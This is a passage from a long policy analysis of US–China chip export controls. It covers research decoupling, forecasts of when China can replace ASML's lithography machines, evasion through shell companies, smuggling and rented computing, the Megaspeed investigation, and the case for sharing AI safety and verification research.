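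*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, found less damage in China. Chinese scientists cited American work less as tensions rose, but the average productivity of researchers in China didn't seem to fall. In the United States, the productivity of scientists of Chinese descent fell by 2 to 6 per cent. The two studies are compatible if the losses in China fell mainly on researchers who had worked most closely with Americans. A state laboratory might employ such people. Neither study followed engineers in fabs, who rarely publish what they know.

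The campaign also changed where people studied and worked. Flynn and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, students of Chinese descent became 16 per cent less likely to take their doctorates in the United States, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay. Many chose other English-speaking countries. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports a fall in the number of authors with posts in both China and the United States. It attributes most of this to fewer Chinese and Chinese-American scholars working with people in China, but says this needs more study. The pandemic closed borders during the same years, and an author may stop declaring a second post without giving it up.

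*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Most felt the threat of investigation, and some, especially younger faculty and holders of federal grants, were thinking of leaving the country. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and those thinking of leaving may not have gone. But in the same team's analysis of author affiliations, departures rose by about 75 per cent after the campaign began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, which works against the goal of keeping know-how out of that country.

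### Engineers who go home

Research restrictions do little about most of the five things that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said could speed up China's makers of chipmaking equipment. These are foreign components, subsidies, copied or stolen designs, the chance to refine machines with fabs willing to use them, and engineers returning from abroad. In 2021 CSET estimated that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for equipment makers outside China. Few returned, but those who did brought valuable engineering know-how and often got top jobs.

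Liang Mong-song's career shows how much expertise one person can bring to a chipmaker, and he was neither a Chinese national nor an academic collaborator. Liang spent 17 years at TSMC, then worked for Samsung until a Taiwanese court barred him from working there for the rest of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, which began making 14 nm chips two years later and went on to 7 nm. SMIC also had foreign machines, state money and thousands of other engineers, so its progress was not all due to Liang. But if people like him helped raise a fab's yield from 20 to 30 per cent, they would increase its output of working chips by half without new machines.

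Gilli and colleagues are more sceptical about how much hiring can help a toolmaker. No individual knows how to build an entire EUV machine, because the knowledge is spread among ASML, its suppliers and many kinds of specialist. A former employee can help with one subsystem, as former ASML staff reportedly have in China's EUV project. Gilli and colleagues still want allied governments to do more to keep such people. A chipmaking process is also the work of many people, but a fab that already runs one can immediately use advice on a particular fault. An experienced recruit may therefore do more for chip output there than at a company trying to build a scanner.

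The restrictions themselves can drive engineers to leave. If 2 per cent of 1,100 engineers left for China in a year, the toolmakers would lose 22 people. If a hostile climate frightened off another 5 per cent, they would lose 55 more. CSET therefore recommended controlling technical data sent to China more tightly, but requiring fewer deemed-export licences and issuing them faster, so that foreign engineers would stay. Critics of such policies most often cite the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California whom American officials accused of communism in 1950. The United States let him leave for China in 1955, and he led its missile programme.

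### Where isolation should matter most

If unwritten knowledge is the hardest to replace, isolation should slow chipmaking more than AI training. The evidence broadly fits. China has had the papers on immersion lithography for two decades without matching ASML's machines, while its AI companies have followed published methods closely and improved on some of them. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution looked up the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had held an American affiliation. A ban on foreign study would probably not have stopped DeepSeek from assembling a strong team, though some of the team's teachers may well have trained abroad.

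Scientists have not always had easy access to published research. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the break in scientific contact between enemy countries during and after the First World War. Scientists who had relied on the best foreign research published less in leading journals afterwards, and their work introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. But journals had stopped crossing the front then, whereas papers now appear online within minutes. Cutting joint projects today stops scientists from talking to each other, but they can still read each other's work.

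The draft treaty assumes that better methods make computing three times as effective each year. At that rate, a state that learned of every improvement six months late would need about 1.7 times as much computing as its rival to train an equally good model, which is equivalent to losing about two-fifths of its chips. A one-month delay would be equivalent to losing about a twelfth. Cutting university ties is unlikely to cause a long delay while the papers remain public. AI companies could cause one by keeping their best methods secret, which doesn't require restricting universities.

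Suppose a country makes 200,000 AI chips this year and increases its output by half each year. Over five years it makes about 2.6 million. If losing foreign chipmaking know-how delayed that growth by a year, it would make 1.8 million over the same period, or 31 per cent fewer. That would be a large effect, but most of the relevant know-how is at TSMC, Samsung and the toolmakers, so grant conditions at American universities would contribute little to the delay.

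Joint academic research matters more while a technology is still in the laboratory. China is exploring a way to make EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of ASML's method. Physicists from Tsinghua University and two German institutes published the first demonstration of the principle in 2021, using an accelerator in Berlin. The joint project gave the Chinese physicists experience they could not have got from reading alone. Gilli and colleagues want allied governments to shut China out of alternatives to ASML's method early. The approach may come to nothing, and an accelerator that produces the right light is still a long way from a machine that prints chips.

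### What the restricting countries lose

American researchers wrote 40 per cent of their papers with foreign partners in 2022, according to *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). China is now often the better-equipped partner. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist who studies quantum materials, told China Daily (*Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling*, 2026) that "researchers in China are the world leaders" in making and measuring many of these materials. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but Kivelson has no obvious reason to exaggerate his dependence on colleagues abroad. He also said that his existing collaborations had not been affected so far because his Chinese partners were not among the excluded institutions.

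China Daily cites a Washington Post analysis of 50,000 of the nearly 500,000 public comments on the OMB rule, which found that at least 88 per cent opposed it. Most people who comment on grant rules receive grants, so this is a poor measure of whether the rule would protect anything. The Quincy Institute, a Washington group that favours restraint in foreign policy, raised the more relevant objection that the rule would leave Americans understanding less about what Chinese scientists can do.

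Restrictions might also reach further than intended. Zhang reports that the campaign group Stand Up for Science argued that the OMB rule would disqualify federally funded work from the fundamental-research exemption. The argument is plausible because the exemption depends on researchers not having accepted limits for security reasons, though BIS could decide that a ban on certain partners does not count as such a limit. If the group is right, ordinary university projects would need export licences to include foreign students, and BIS would have to process the applications with the same staff it needs to catch smugglers.

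### Keeping safety research open

Research on AI safety tries to make AI systems reliable and controllable, and to detect dangerous ones. The case for sharing it with rivals is that an accident in one country could harm everyone. Learning how to prevent one doesn't give a rival more chips. The case for sharing research on verification is even stronger, because each side has to trust the tools that check the other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most methods for checking a treaty on AI would need years of research before they could be used. Some of them, such as a data centre that both sides trust to re-run parts of each other's training, would be hard for one country to develop alone.

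Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of estimating the size of a blast. Two years later the governments agreed on verification rules, which allowed a treaty limiting nuclear tests to take effect.

The objection is that safety work can also make AI more capable. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and far more useful, and testing a model for dangerous abilities can teach others how to bring them out. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues weighed such risks for each area of research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), and judged verification and shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation. Even in those areas, both governments would want to keep their most sensitive chips and models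 out of the joint work.

American policy does not clearly allow for any of this. The 2024 science agreement leaves AI out, and neither the SIRA Act nor the OMB proposal exempts safety research. An agency could waive the SIRA Act for a project with a "clearly defined" scientific or security purpose that the agency could not reasonably achieve another way. It would have to notify Congress within 30 days. Research on verifying an AI treaty with China would seem to qualify, but an official would have to sign the waiver, name the American scientists and defend the decision to the committee that wrote the ban.

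## How soon can a state replace what it is denied?

Export controls lose most of their effect once the target state can make the withheld goods itself. China is closer to this for some machines than for others. Chinese companies already sell good etchers and have just begun building immersion scanners, but the one known Chinese EUV machine had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. Published forecasts of when China will catch up in lithography range from 2028 to 2044, partly because forecasters define catching up differently.

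### Dates from ASML's history

AI Futures Project and the blog The Substrate published the most detailed public forecast in June 2026. It estimates when China will reach two milestones: large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese immersion machines, and of 5 nm or finer chips on Chinese EUV machines. It assumes that China will take as long to get from an early stage of lithography to a later one as ASML and its customers did.

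One of its two methods compares products. In 2025 SMIC was testing an immersion machine for 28 nm chips from the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng. AI Futures Project judged it roughly equal to what ASML had in 2007. ASML brought out the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, in 2015, and TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018. If China takes as long from the same point, the dates are

2025 + (2015 − 2007) = 2033

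2025 + (2018 − 2007) = 2036

The other method compares whole industries, counting from the year work on a technology began. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988 and ASML sold its first in 1991, 30 and 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. For EUV, 23 years passed between the founding of a research consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020.

| | Earlier date | Later date |
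| --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion DUV, by industry | 2002 (founding of the toolmaker SMEE) + 30 = 2032 | 2011 (SMEE's first DUV machine) + 27 = 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, by product | 2025 (Yuliangsheng's machine) + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV, by industry | 2015 (China's industrial plan) + 23 = 2038 | 2021 (Huawei's move into chipmaking equipment) + 23 = 2044 |
| EUV, by product | 2025 (China's prototype) + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

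The dates are less precise than they look. They are based almost entirely on one company's experience, and they depend heavily on the starting year. SMEE's original project failed, and the government relaunched the effort in 2008. Counting from 2008 would move the earliest date for immersion DUV from 2032 to 2038. The product comparison avoids that problem, but it requires matching ASML's old machines to Chinese ones that few outsiders have seen.

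AI Futures Project treats the dates as a starting point and gives reasons they could be earlier or later. Chinese engineers know which approaches failed, so they can skip xenon, which ASML tried as a source of EUV light before settling on tin. They also have state money, and AI may help them write control software and run simulations. But their suppliers have less experience than ASML's had, and Chinese fabs may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer.

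ASML's pace may also be a poor guide because nobody needed a 7 nm machine in 2007. Chipmakers went through several generations before reaching 7 nm, and ASML improved its machines to keep up. China wants 7 nm production now. If China moved twice as fast as ASML did after 2007, the product comparison would give 2029 or 2030 instead of 2033 to 2036.

### What counts as success

Other forecasters give much earlier dates for immersion DUV. UBS analysts expect high-volume manufacturing of the machines in China within two to five years (2028 to 2031, counting from 2026), according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry association, told Zhang that Chinese lithography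 would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, fourteen years before TSMC used such machines for 7 nm production. Two forecasters who agree about every stage of China's progress could therefore give dates fourteen years apart if one means the first machine and the other means 7 nm chips in volume. UBS's milestone concerns the number of machines China can make, and a factory could make a hundred a year without any of them being accurate enough for 7 nm.

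The EUV forecasts hardly conflict. AI Futures Project matches China's 2025 prototype to demonstration machines that ASML shipped two to four years before its first full prototype in 2010. At ASML's pace, China would have a full prototype between 2027 and 2029, which is consistent with Patel's prediction. UBS used patents on light sources and lasers to place China where ASML was in 2004, fifteen years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Fifteen years from 2026 is 2041, which is within AI Futures Project's range. Patents are weak evidence of a secret project's progress, though, because its engineers may not file any.

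ASML's chief executives have estimated how far China is behind more often than they have predicted when it will catch up. In 2024 the company's chief executive said China was 10 to 15 years behind. Fouquet, as chief executive, gave the same figure in November 2026 and attributed it to China's lack of EUV machines, according to *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. He added that the DUV machines ASML sells to China use a design from 2015. The head of Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, puts the EUV gap at about 15 years, according to Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026). Both companies benefit if governments believe that selling older machines preserves the West's lead, but their EUV estimates are close to those of forecasters who don't sell machines.

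Some of the disagreement about immersion DUV is real. Patel and UBS expect China to build the machines in quantity soon, while AI Futures Project thinks any forecast of 7 nm production on them in the 2020s needs strong justification. Both could be right if turning a 28 nm machine into a 7 nm one takes long enough.

### Chinese immersion machines in 2026

Chinese lithography machines have often been announced before they were ready for commercial use. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder claimed online that the company had a 28 nm machine, then deleted the post. Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"* reports that in September 2024 the industry ministry announced two domestic DUV machines but said they had not reached the market. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had approved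 domestic machines but no chipmaker had dared switch one on in its fab.

The evidence is better for the latest machines, because chipmakers are trying them. Tom's Hardware compared the machine SMIC began testing in 2025 to ASML's NXT:1950i, which first shipped in 2009. According to the article, SMIC was more likely printing its first test patterns than making chips to sell.

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. The next day Potkin (2026) wrote for Reuters that this was Aishengna, the company that might take over ASML's servicing work, and that it had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Potkin relied on one unnamed source, who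 said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

"Mass production" overstates what Aishengna is doing. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Herald Business' *China begins producing DUV lithography machines, sending semiconductor equipment stocks tumbling*, and Gilli and colleagues consider Aishengna's machines to be still in development. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* reports that late deliveries by Chinese suppliers have held back output and that some critical parts come from Japan. The Japanese government could therefore slow the project further by restricting those parts. But two days after Potkin's article, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that trials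 at 28 nm had begun. If so, it had delivered the whole year's planned output by July.

The news changes the long-range forecast only slightly. AI Futures Project had expected China to have a machine like the NXT:1950i in 2027. If Aishengna's machine is that good, it arrived a year early. ASML and TSMC took six to nine years to get from the NXT:1950i to 7 nm, so the forecast dates for 7 nm become 2032 to 2035.

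SMEE has continued to make simpler "dry" machines, which have air instead of water under the lens. In November 2026 it claimed that several were running in Chinese fabs, which it didn't name, and had helped produce more than 10 million wafers, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. Five months earlier, AI Futures Project had found that customers used SMEE's machines mostly for packaging chips. Herald Business reports that Chinese customers recently accepted price rises of about 10 per cent on some of ASML's simpler DUV machines. They would have had less reason to accept the increases if SMEE's machines were a good substitute.

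Commercial 7 nm production may be the wrong test for a state that mainly wants AI chips. Many layers of a 7 nm chip are coarse enough for a 28 nm machine to print. A fab could print those layers on Chinese scanners and keep its ASML machines for the finest ones, years before any Chinese machine could print every layer. Aishengna's planned 25 machines would add only 7 per cent to the 343 immersion scanners that China had imported by early 2026. Yet on the earlier estimate, ten scanners running at half speed could print all the AI dies Huawei wanted in 2026.

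### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project, with Huawei heavily involved, had built a machine in Shenzhen that produces EUV light. Former ASML engineers led much of the work, which people on the project said would have been "nearly impossible" without the engineers' "intimate knowledge" of ASML's technology. The team used parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries who hid the buyer's identity. Some parts came from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and try to rebuild them, with a bonus for each success. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

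The prototype is good evidence that former employees and salvaged parts can save years of early work. They help much less with building many machines, because old ASML parts are scarce and handmade copies are hard to produce in large numbers. Gilli and colleagues think the hardest task is getting all the parts to work at once. A laser hits droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second, and its heat and vibration must not disturb mirrors and moving tables that have almost no room for error. ASML learned to manage this over many years of failures in its customers' fabs.

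A state with a working EUV scanner would also need other equipment and materials for EUV production. Tokyo Electron makes essentially all the machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist, and a few Japanese companies dominate the supply of the resist. Another Japanese company, Lasertec, has a near-monopoly on machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light. A state willing to pay almost anything might make a small number of chips on a slow and unreliable EUV scanner, but only if it could also get this equipment and resist.

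### Etching and deposition

Chinese toolmakers are much closer to their foreign competitors in etching and deposition. In February 2015, years before the broad controls of 2022, BIS concluded that the Chinese company AMEC could supply etchers comparable to American ones, and dropped a national-security control on such equipment. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, had worked for Lam Research and Applied Materials, and TSMC later used the company's etchers in advanced fabs.

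Etchers are easier to replace than scanners, partly because a fab can try a Chinese etcher with little risk. Engineers can put a Chinese chamber beside a foreign one, run the same step on both and compare the wafers. If the Chinese chamber is slower, the fab can buy more. A new scanner is riskier to try because it has to print over layers that the fab may have spent weeks making.

CSIS cites a Bernstein forecast from September 2024 that China would probably beat the targets it set in 2015 for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment. The equipment target for the 20 to 14 nm generations was a 30 per cent Chinese share by 2025. Since the forecast, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has passed a quarter, though that figure includes machines for much older chips. AI Futures Project says that fabs are buying more Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning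 machines in response to the controls. Chinese companies remain weaker in inspection, where KLA leads the market. A ban on foreign etchers would therefore disrupt Chinese fabs less, and for a shorter time, than a ban on foreign scanners or inspection machines.

### Using the stockpile

Fabs can use the foreign machines they have stockpiled while they wait for Chinese ones. The rush to stockpile may be over, since China's share of ASML's sales fell from 33 per cent in 2025 to about 20 per cent in 2026. Tighter rules and strong demand from other countries could also explain the fall.

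If Chinese 7 nm scanners arrived in 2033, the imported ones would have to last about seven years. In the earlier model of scanners without service, about two-thirds would still work by then if fabs stripped dead machines for parts, or one-third at the higher fault rate. So China could probably keep making advanced chips at a reduced rate until replacements came, unless it ran out of a part it couldn't copy. Increasing output would be much harder.

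Stockpiling can also delay replacement. CSIS suggests that the rush to buy foreign machines temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones, because a fab with imported etchers in storage has little need to buy more from AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker. Years of warnings before a ban may therefore let the target state stockpile more foreign machines but reduce sales for its own toolmakers.

### The Sunway TaihuLight

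Supporters and opponents of denial can both cite the US decision to refuse Intel a licence to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The decision became public in April 2015. American officials believed that China was using its supercomputers for nuclear weapons work.

In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which performed 93 quadrillion operations a second on the standard test, nearly three times as many as Tianhe-2. It used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years. Opponents of export controls often describe it as China's response to the refusal.

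The refusal in April 2015 is unlikely to have started the project. Designing a new processor and building a supercomputer around it takes several years, so the engineers must have begun well before then. China had already built a smaller supercomputer in 2011 with an earlier chip from the same family. The refusal may still have brought the project more money and prestige.

The refusal delayed the upgrade of Tianhe-2, the machine it targeted, by about three years. The operators had planned the upgrade for 2015 but had to wait for accelerators that NUDT, the military university that built the computer, was developing. The upgraded machine didn't appear in the world rankings until 2018. China still topped the rankings because another team had a substitute nearly ready.

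TaihuLight also shows why computers are easier to replace than lithography machines. Its memory was slow for a computer of its size, and it reached less than 1 per cent of its theoretical speed on a test closer to much scientific work. The government could still find it very useful, and could make up for modest processors by using a great many of them. Adding more lithography machines doesn't make up for inaccurate ones, because every chip they print may be faulty. China had replaced the product it was refused, but the factory, which the chip's makers never named, almost certainly used imported chipmaking machines.

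### How denial changes the effort

The idea that denial merely reveals an existing effort fits lithography less well than it fits the supercomputer. China had been funding work on scanners since 2002, but after twenty years SMEE had sold very little for the main stages of chipmaking. Chinese fabs could buy most of ASML's DUV machines throughout that time, so they had no reason to struggle with a worse one.

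Export controls then gave Huawei and SMIC reasons to support Chinese chipmaking equipment. After Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, it put its engineers and money into developing this equipment. Its spin-off SiCarrier started in 2021, and SiCarrier's affiliate Yuliangsheng in 2022. SMIC could no longer buy the scanners it needed to expand advanced production, so it stood to gain from helping to improve a Chinese one. ASML had relied on similar help from TSMC, where the manager responsible for EUV described the two companies as "one team". The controls have probably brought Chinese immersion scanners forward by some years, though nobody can say how many.

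Export controls have also made it harder for China to develop replacements. Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and expert advice until October 2022, but now they legally can't. The net effect probably differs between machines. Chinese etchers were already competitive, so a protected market mostly helps their makers sell more. For EUV machines, the lack of suppliers and experience matters more than any lack of motivation.

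Denial can be worthwhile even if it speeds up replacement. Suppose a full ban at the end of 2026 brought Chinese 7 nm scanners forward from 2038 to 2033. Chinese fabs would be short of new scanners for about seven years, but foreign governments would lose their leverage five years sooner. A government that expects the decisive advances in AI before 2033 might gladly accept that. The lost leverage would matter much more to a coalition that wanted to enforce a halt on AI development for decades.

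## How the rules are evaded and policed

A state that can't yet make good scanners or AI chips may still obtain foreign ones by getting around the rules. Some methods, such as smuggling, are crimes. Others were lawful when companies used them, because a rule covered only a particular firm or building and the trade moved to another. Investigators can prosecute smugglers, but to stop a lawful workaround they have to persuade officials to change the rule.

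### New companies and neighbouring fabs

An Entity List entry covers only the company it names. If the owners start another company, toolmakers can supply it until BIS lists it too, unless they know the goods will go on to the listed one. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, October 2024), a SemiAnalysis report, estimated that a network of chip companies tied to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines that year, more than all but three companies in the world. Many firms in the network were not on the list. One of them, Pengjin High-Tech, was building a fab across the street from PXW, which was listed. Pengjin said it would make gallium nitride chips, but it could import nearly every machine that a 7 nm fab needs.

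To catch this, an inspector would have to know who controls the new company and where its machines end up. Company registers list shareholders but don't always show who gives the orders. Satellite photographs don't show whether a machine delivered to one fab has moved to the fab next door.

BIS tried to deal with the ownership problem in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List's restrictions to any company that listed companies own by half or more. Their stakes are added together, so the rule covers a firm in which two listed companies hold 30 and 25 per cent. President Trump agreed to suspend this rule, and Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* gives 9 November 2026 as the end of the pause. Whether the rule took effect then is unclear. Two weeks later, BIS listed the cloud company Megaspeed and named six linked firms separately. If the rule had been in force,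 BIS wouldn't have needed to name any that Megaspeed owned by half or more, but the links may not have involved ownership.

Even if it were in force, the rule would not cover an important part of Huawei's network. A Shenzhen city agency owns PXW, SwaySure and PST, so Huawei can work closely with them without holding any shares.

A similar problem arises at one SMIC site, where Patel and colleagues describe two fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automatic overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. One building made advanced chips and was on the Entity List. The other officially made older types and could import machines that the first could not. Patel and colleagues think it obvious that the two share equipment, but they infer this from the bridge and cite no record of what crossed it.

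An inspector would need the fab's production records, which log the machines each wafer has passed through, because finding every machine in the right building would reveal very little. The inspector would also need a way to verify that SMIC had not altered the records. American officials can visit Chinese fabs only with the Chinese government's agreement. The MATCH Act would remove the need for these checks by banning supplies to all of SMIC's plants.

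Changing a label can also put a factory outside the rules. The memory maker CXMT renamed its process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm, just above the 18 nm limit in the 2022 controls. The 2023 rules then changed how half-pitch is calculated, which removed the process from restriction, according to Patel and colleagues, although CXMT had not changed how it made the chips. A chip's dimensions are easier to check than what happens inside a fab, since anyone can buy a memory chip, cut it open and measure it, but an accurate measurement doesn't help if the legal formula misclassifies the process.

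BIS sometimes has enough information to act but does not. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. During that time, the administration held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including CXMT and the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid further tension with Beijing.

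### Parts and machines from third countries

Until late 2024, toolmakers could lawfully avoid some American rules by selling from their factories in other countries. According to Patel and colleagues, Lam Research could not ship a certain etching chamber from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab, but it could sell the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia as long as no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. To find a violation, an inspector would have needed to know the nationality of everyone involved. BIS closed much of this gap in December 2024, when it extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to many machines built in countries such as Malaysia.

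Spare parts are harder to track than whole machines. A dealer can order a vacuum pump or a gas valve for a customer in one country and then send it to another country. Thousands of ordinary factories use the same parts, so the order looks normal. To trace a part, an inspector would need its serial number and access to the machine it was fitted to. Trade statistics can help by showing, for example, that a country with few chip factories has begun importing far more etcher parts than it could use, but the inspector still has to find the dealer.

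BIS relies heavily on end-use checks. It carries out some before granting a licence and others by visiting after the goods have arrived, according to OIG (2026), the Commerce Department inspector general's audit of how BIS detected breaches of the controls on Russia and Belarus. If an officer can't complete a check, the exporter may lose the ability to ship to that customer, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*. Exporters therefore have a reason to avoid customers who might refuse a visit. The threat has less effect on a dealer who can close one company and open another.

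### Smuggled chips

In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had detained two men over an alleged plot to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced the labels on H100s and H200s with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", before shipping them. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* reported that the owner of a Houston company had already pleaded guilty. At about $30,000 each, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips.

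Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports a later, larger case in which a Californian was arrested and accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of chips. By November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six investigations, which it said involved billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Experts cited by the New York Times thought smugglers might have moved hundreds of thousands of chips to China. A billion dollars would buy about 33,000 chips, so the prosecutions could cover a large or small share of the smuggling.

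A customs inspector who opened one of the "Sandkyan" boxes would have had to recognise the chip without its label. After delivery, an inspector needs to know which serial numbers the seller shipped and where each chip is now. One visit may not be enough, because the owner can move the chips afterwards.

A bill before Congress would make the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to Global News. One way is for a trusted server to send a coded question that only a particular chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answered a Singapore server that quickly could not be in Shenzhen. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret code. If a chip is switched off, the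 inspector learns only that it has stopped answering.

### Rented computing

A Chinese company can avoid smuggling chips by renting them in Malaysia. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules because the customer received no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that advice with the rule of November 2026, which treats a change to a forbidden use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chip stays in the same rack.

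VOA says the limit of 12 million TPP for customers from restricted countries equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The earlier figure of 760 was for H100s. Both figures are consistent with the limit, because 12 million divided by 330 is about 36,000 TPP per chip, roughly the rating of Nvidia's newer B200.

The limit is low for a large data centre: running 760 H100s takes about a megawatt, while a big AI data centre uses hundreds of megawatts. WilmerHale points out that the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies order more than twice as much computing without a licence. But the limit still allows a useful amount of computing. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would need a little under four months to do the 3 × 10²⁴ operations it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

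A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between two sites, because the rule counts the capacity of "linked data centres" together if they share work as a single system. The customer could apparently still rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected providers. That would work well for running a finished model for many users, but would be awkward for training a large one, because the chips need to exchange data constantly during training. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use.

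Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, ending on 17 February 2027. The threat of future export restrictions matters much less to an operator that has all the chips it needs than to one that wants newer chips or spare parts.

The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thinks the risk of diversion is high. American-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the recipients and quantities. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

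The rented-computing controls exempt computing for "commercial recommender systems", which are programs that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as those that choose the next video on a social media site. The exemption excludes anything that generates new content, and anyone relying on it must file a report with BIS. Compliance is hard to verify because the same chips can also train language models. An inspector would have to know what software the customer runs, and cloud companies often promise not to look at what their customers are running.

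To enforce the rest of the rule, an inspector has to find out who the customer is. A Chinese developer might rent computing power through a company in Singapore, or have that company train a model on its behalf, and Holland & Knight explain that the rule covers both arrangements. Exporters must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. BIS then doesn't need to prove what the exporter knew, but convincing false records could still deceive both the exporter and BIS.

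Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An unexplained fall in power use could reveal that chips had been moved, but it would not identify who was renting the remaining chips.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over rented computing. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the authority without it.

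BIS claims that some rental arrangements were already illegal. It reads the 2023 licence requirement as covering chips that a Chinese company bought through others and chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier data centres contestable. BIS has nevertheless invited companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

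### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed's case shows that smuggling and renting can be hard to tell apart. The company began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It then bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that trade records showed most of this hardware came through the American branch of a Chinese company that the United States had penalised for supplying the Chinese military.

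In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. According to an Arabic account of the investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, American officials worried that Megaspeed might send the boxes elsewhere after the visit. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive proof.

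The US Commerce and Justice Departments later published a chronology, which Global News summarises. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, who led it at the time. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. The two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

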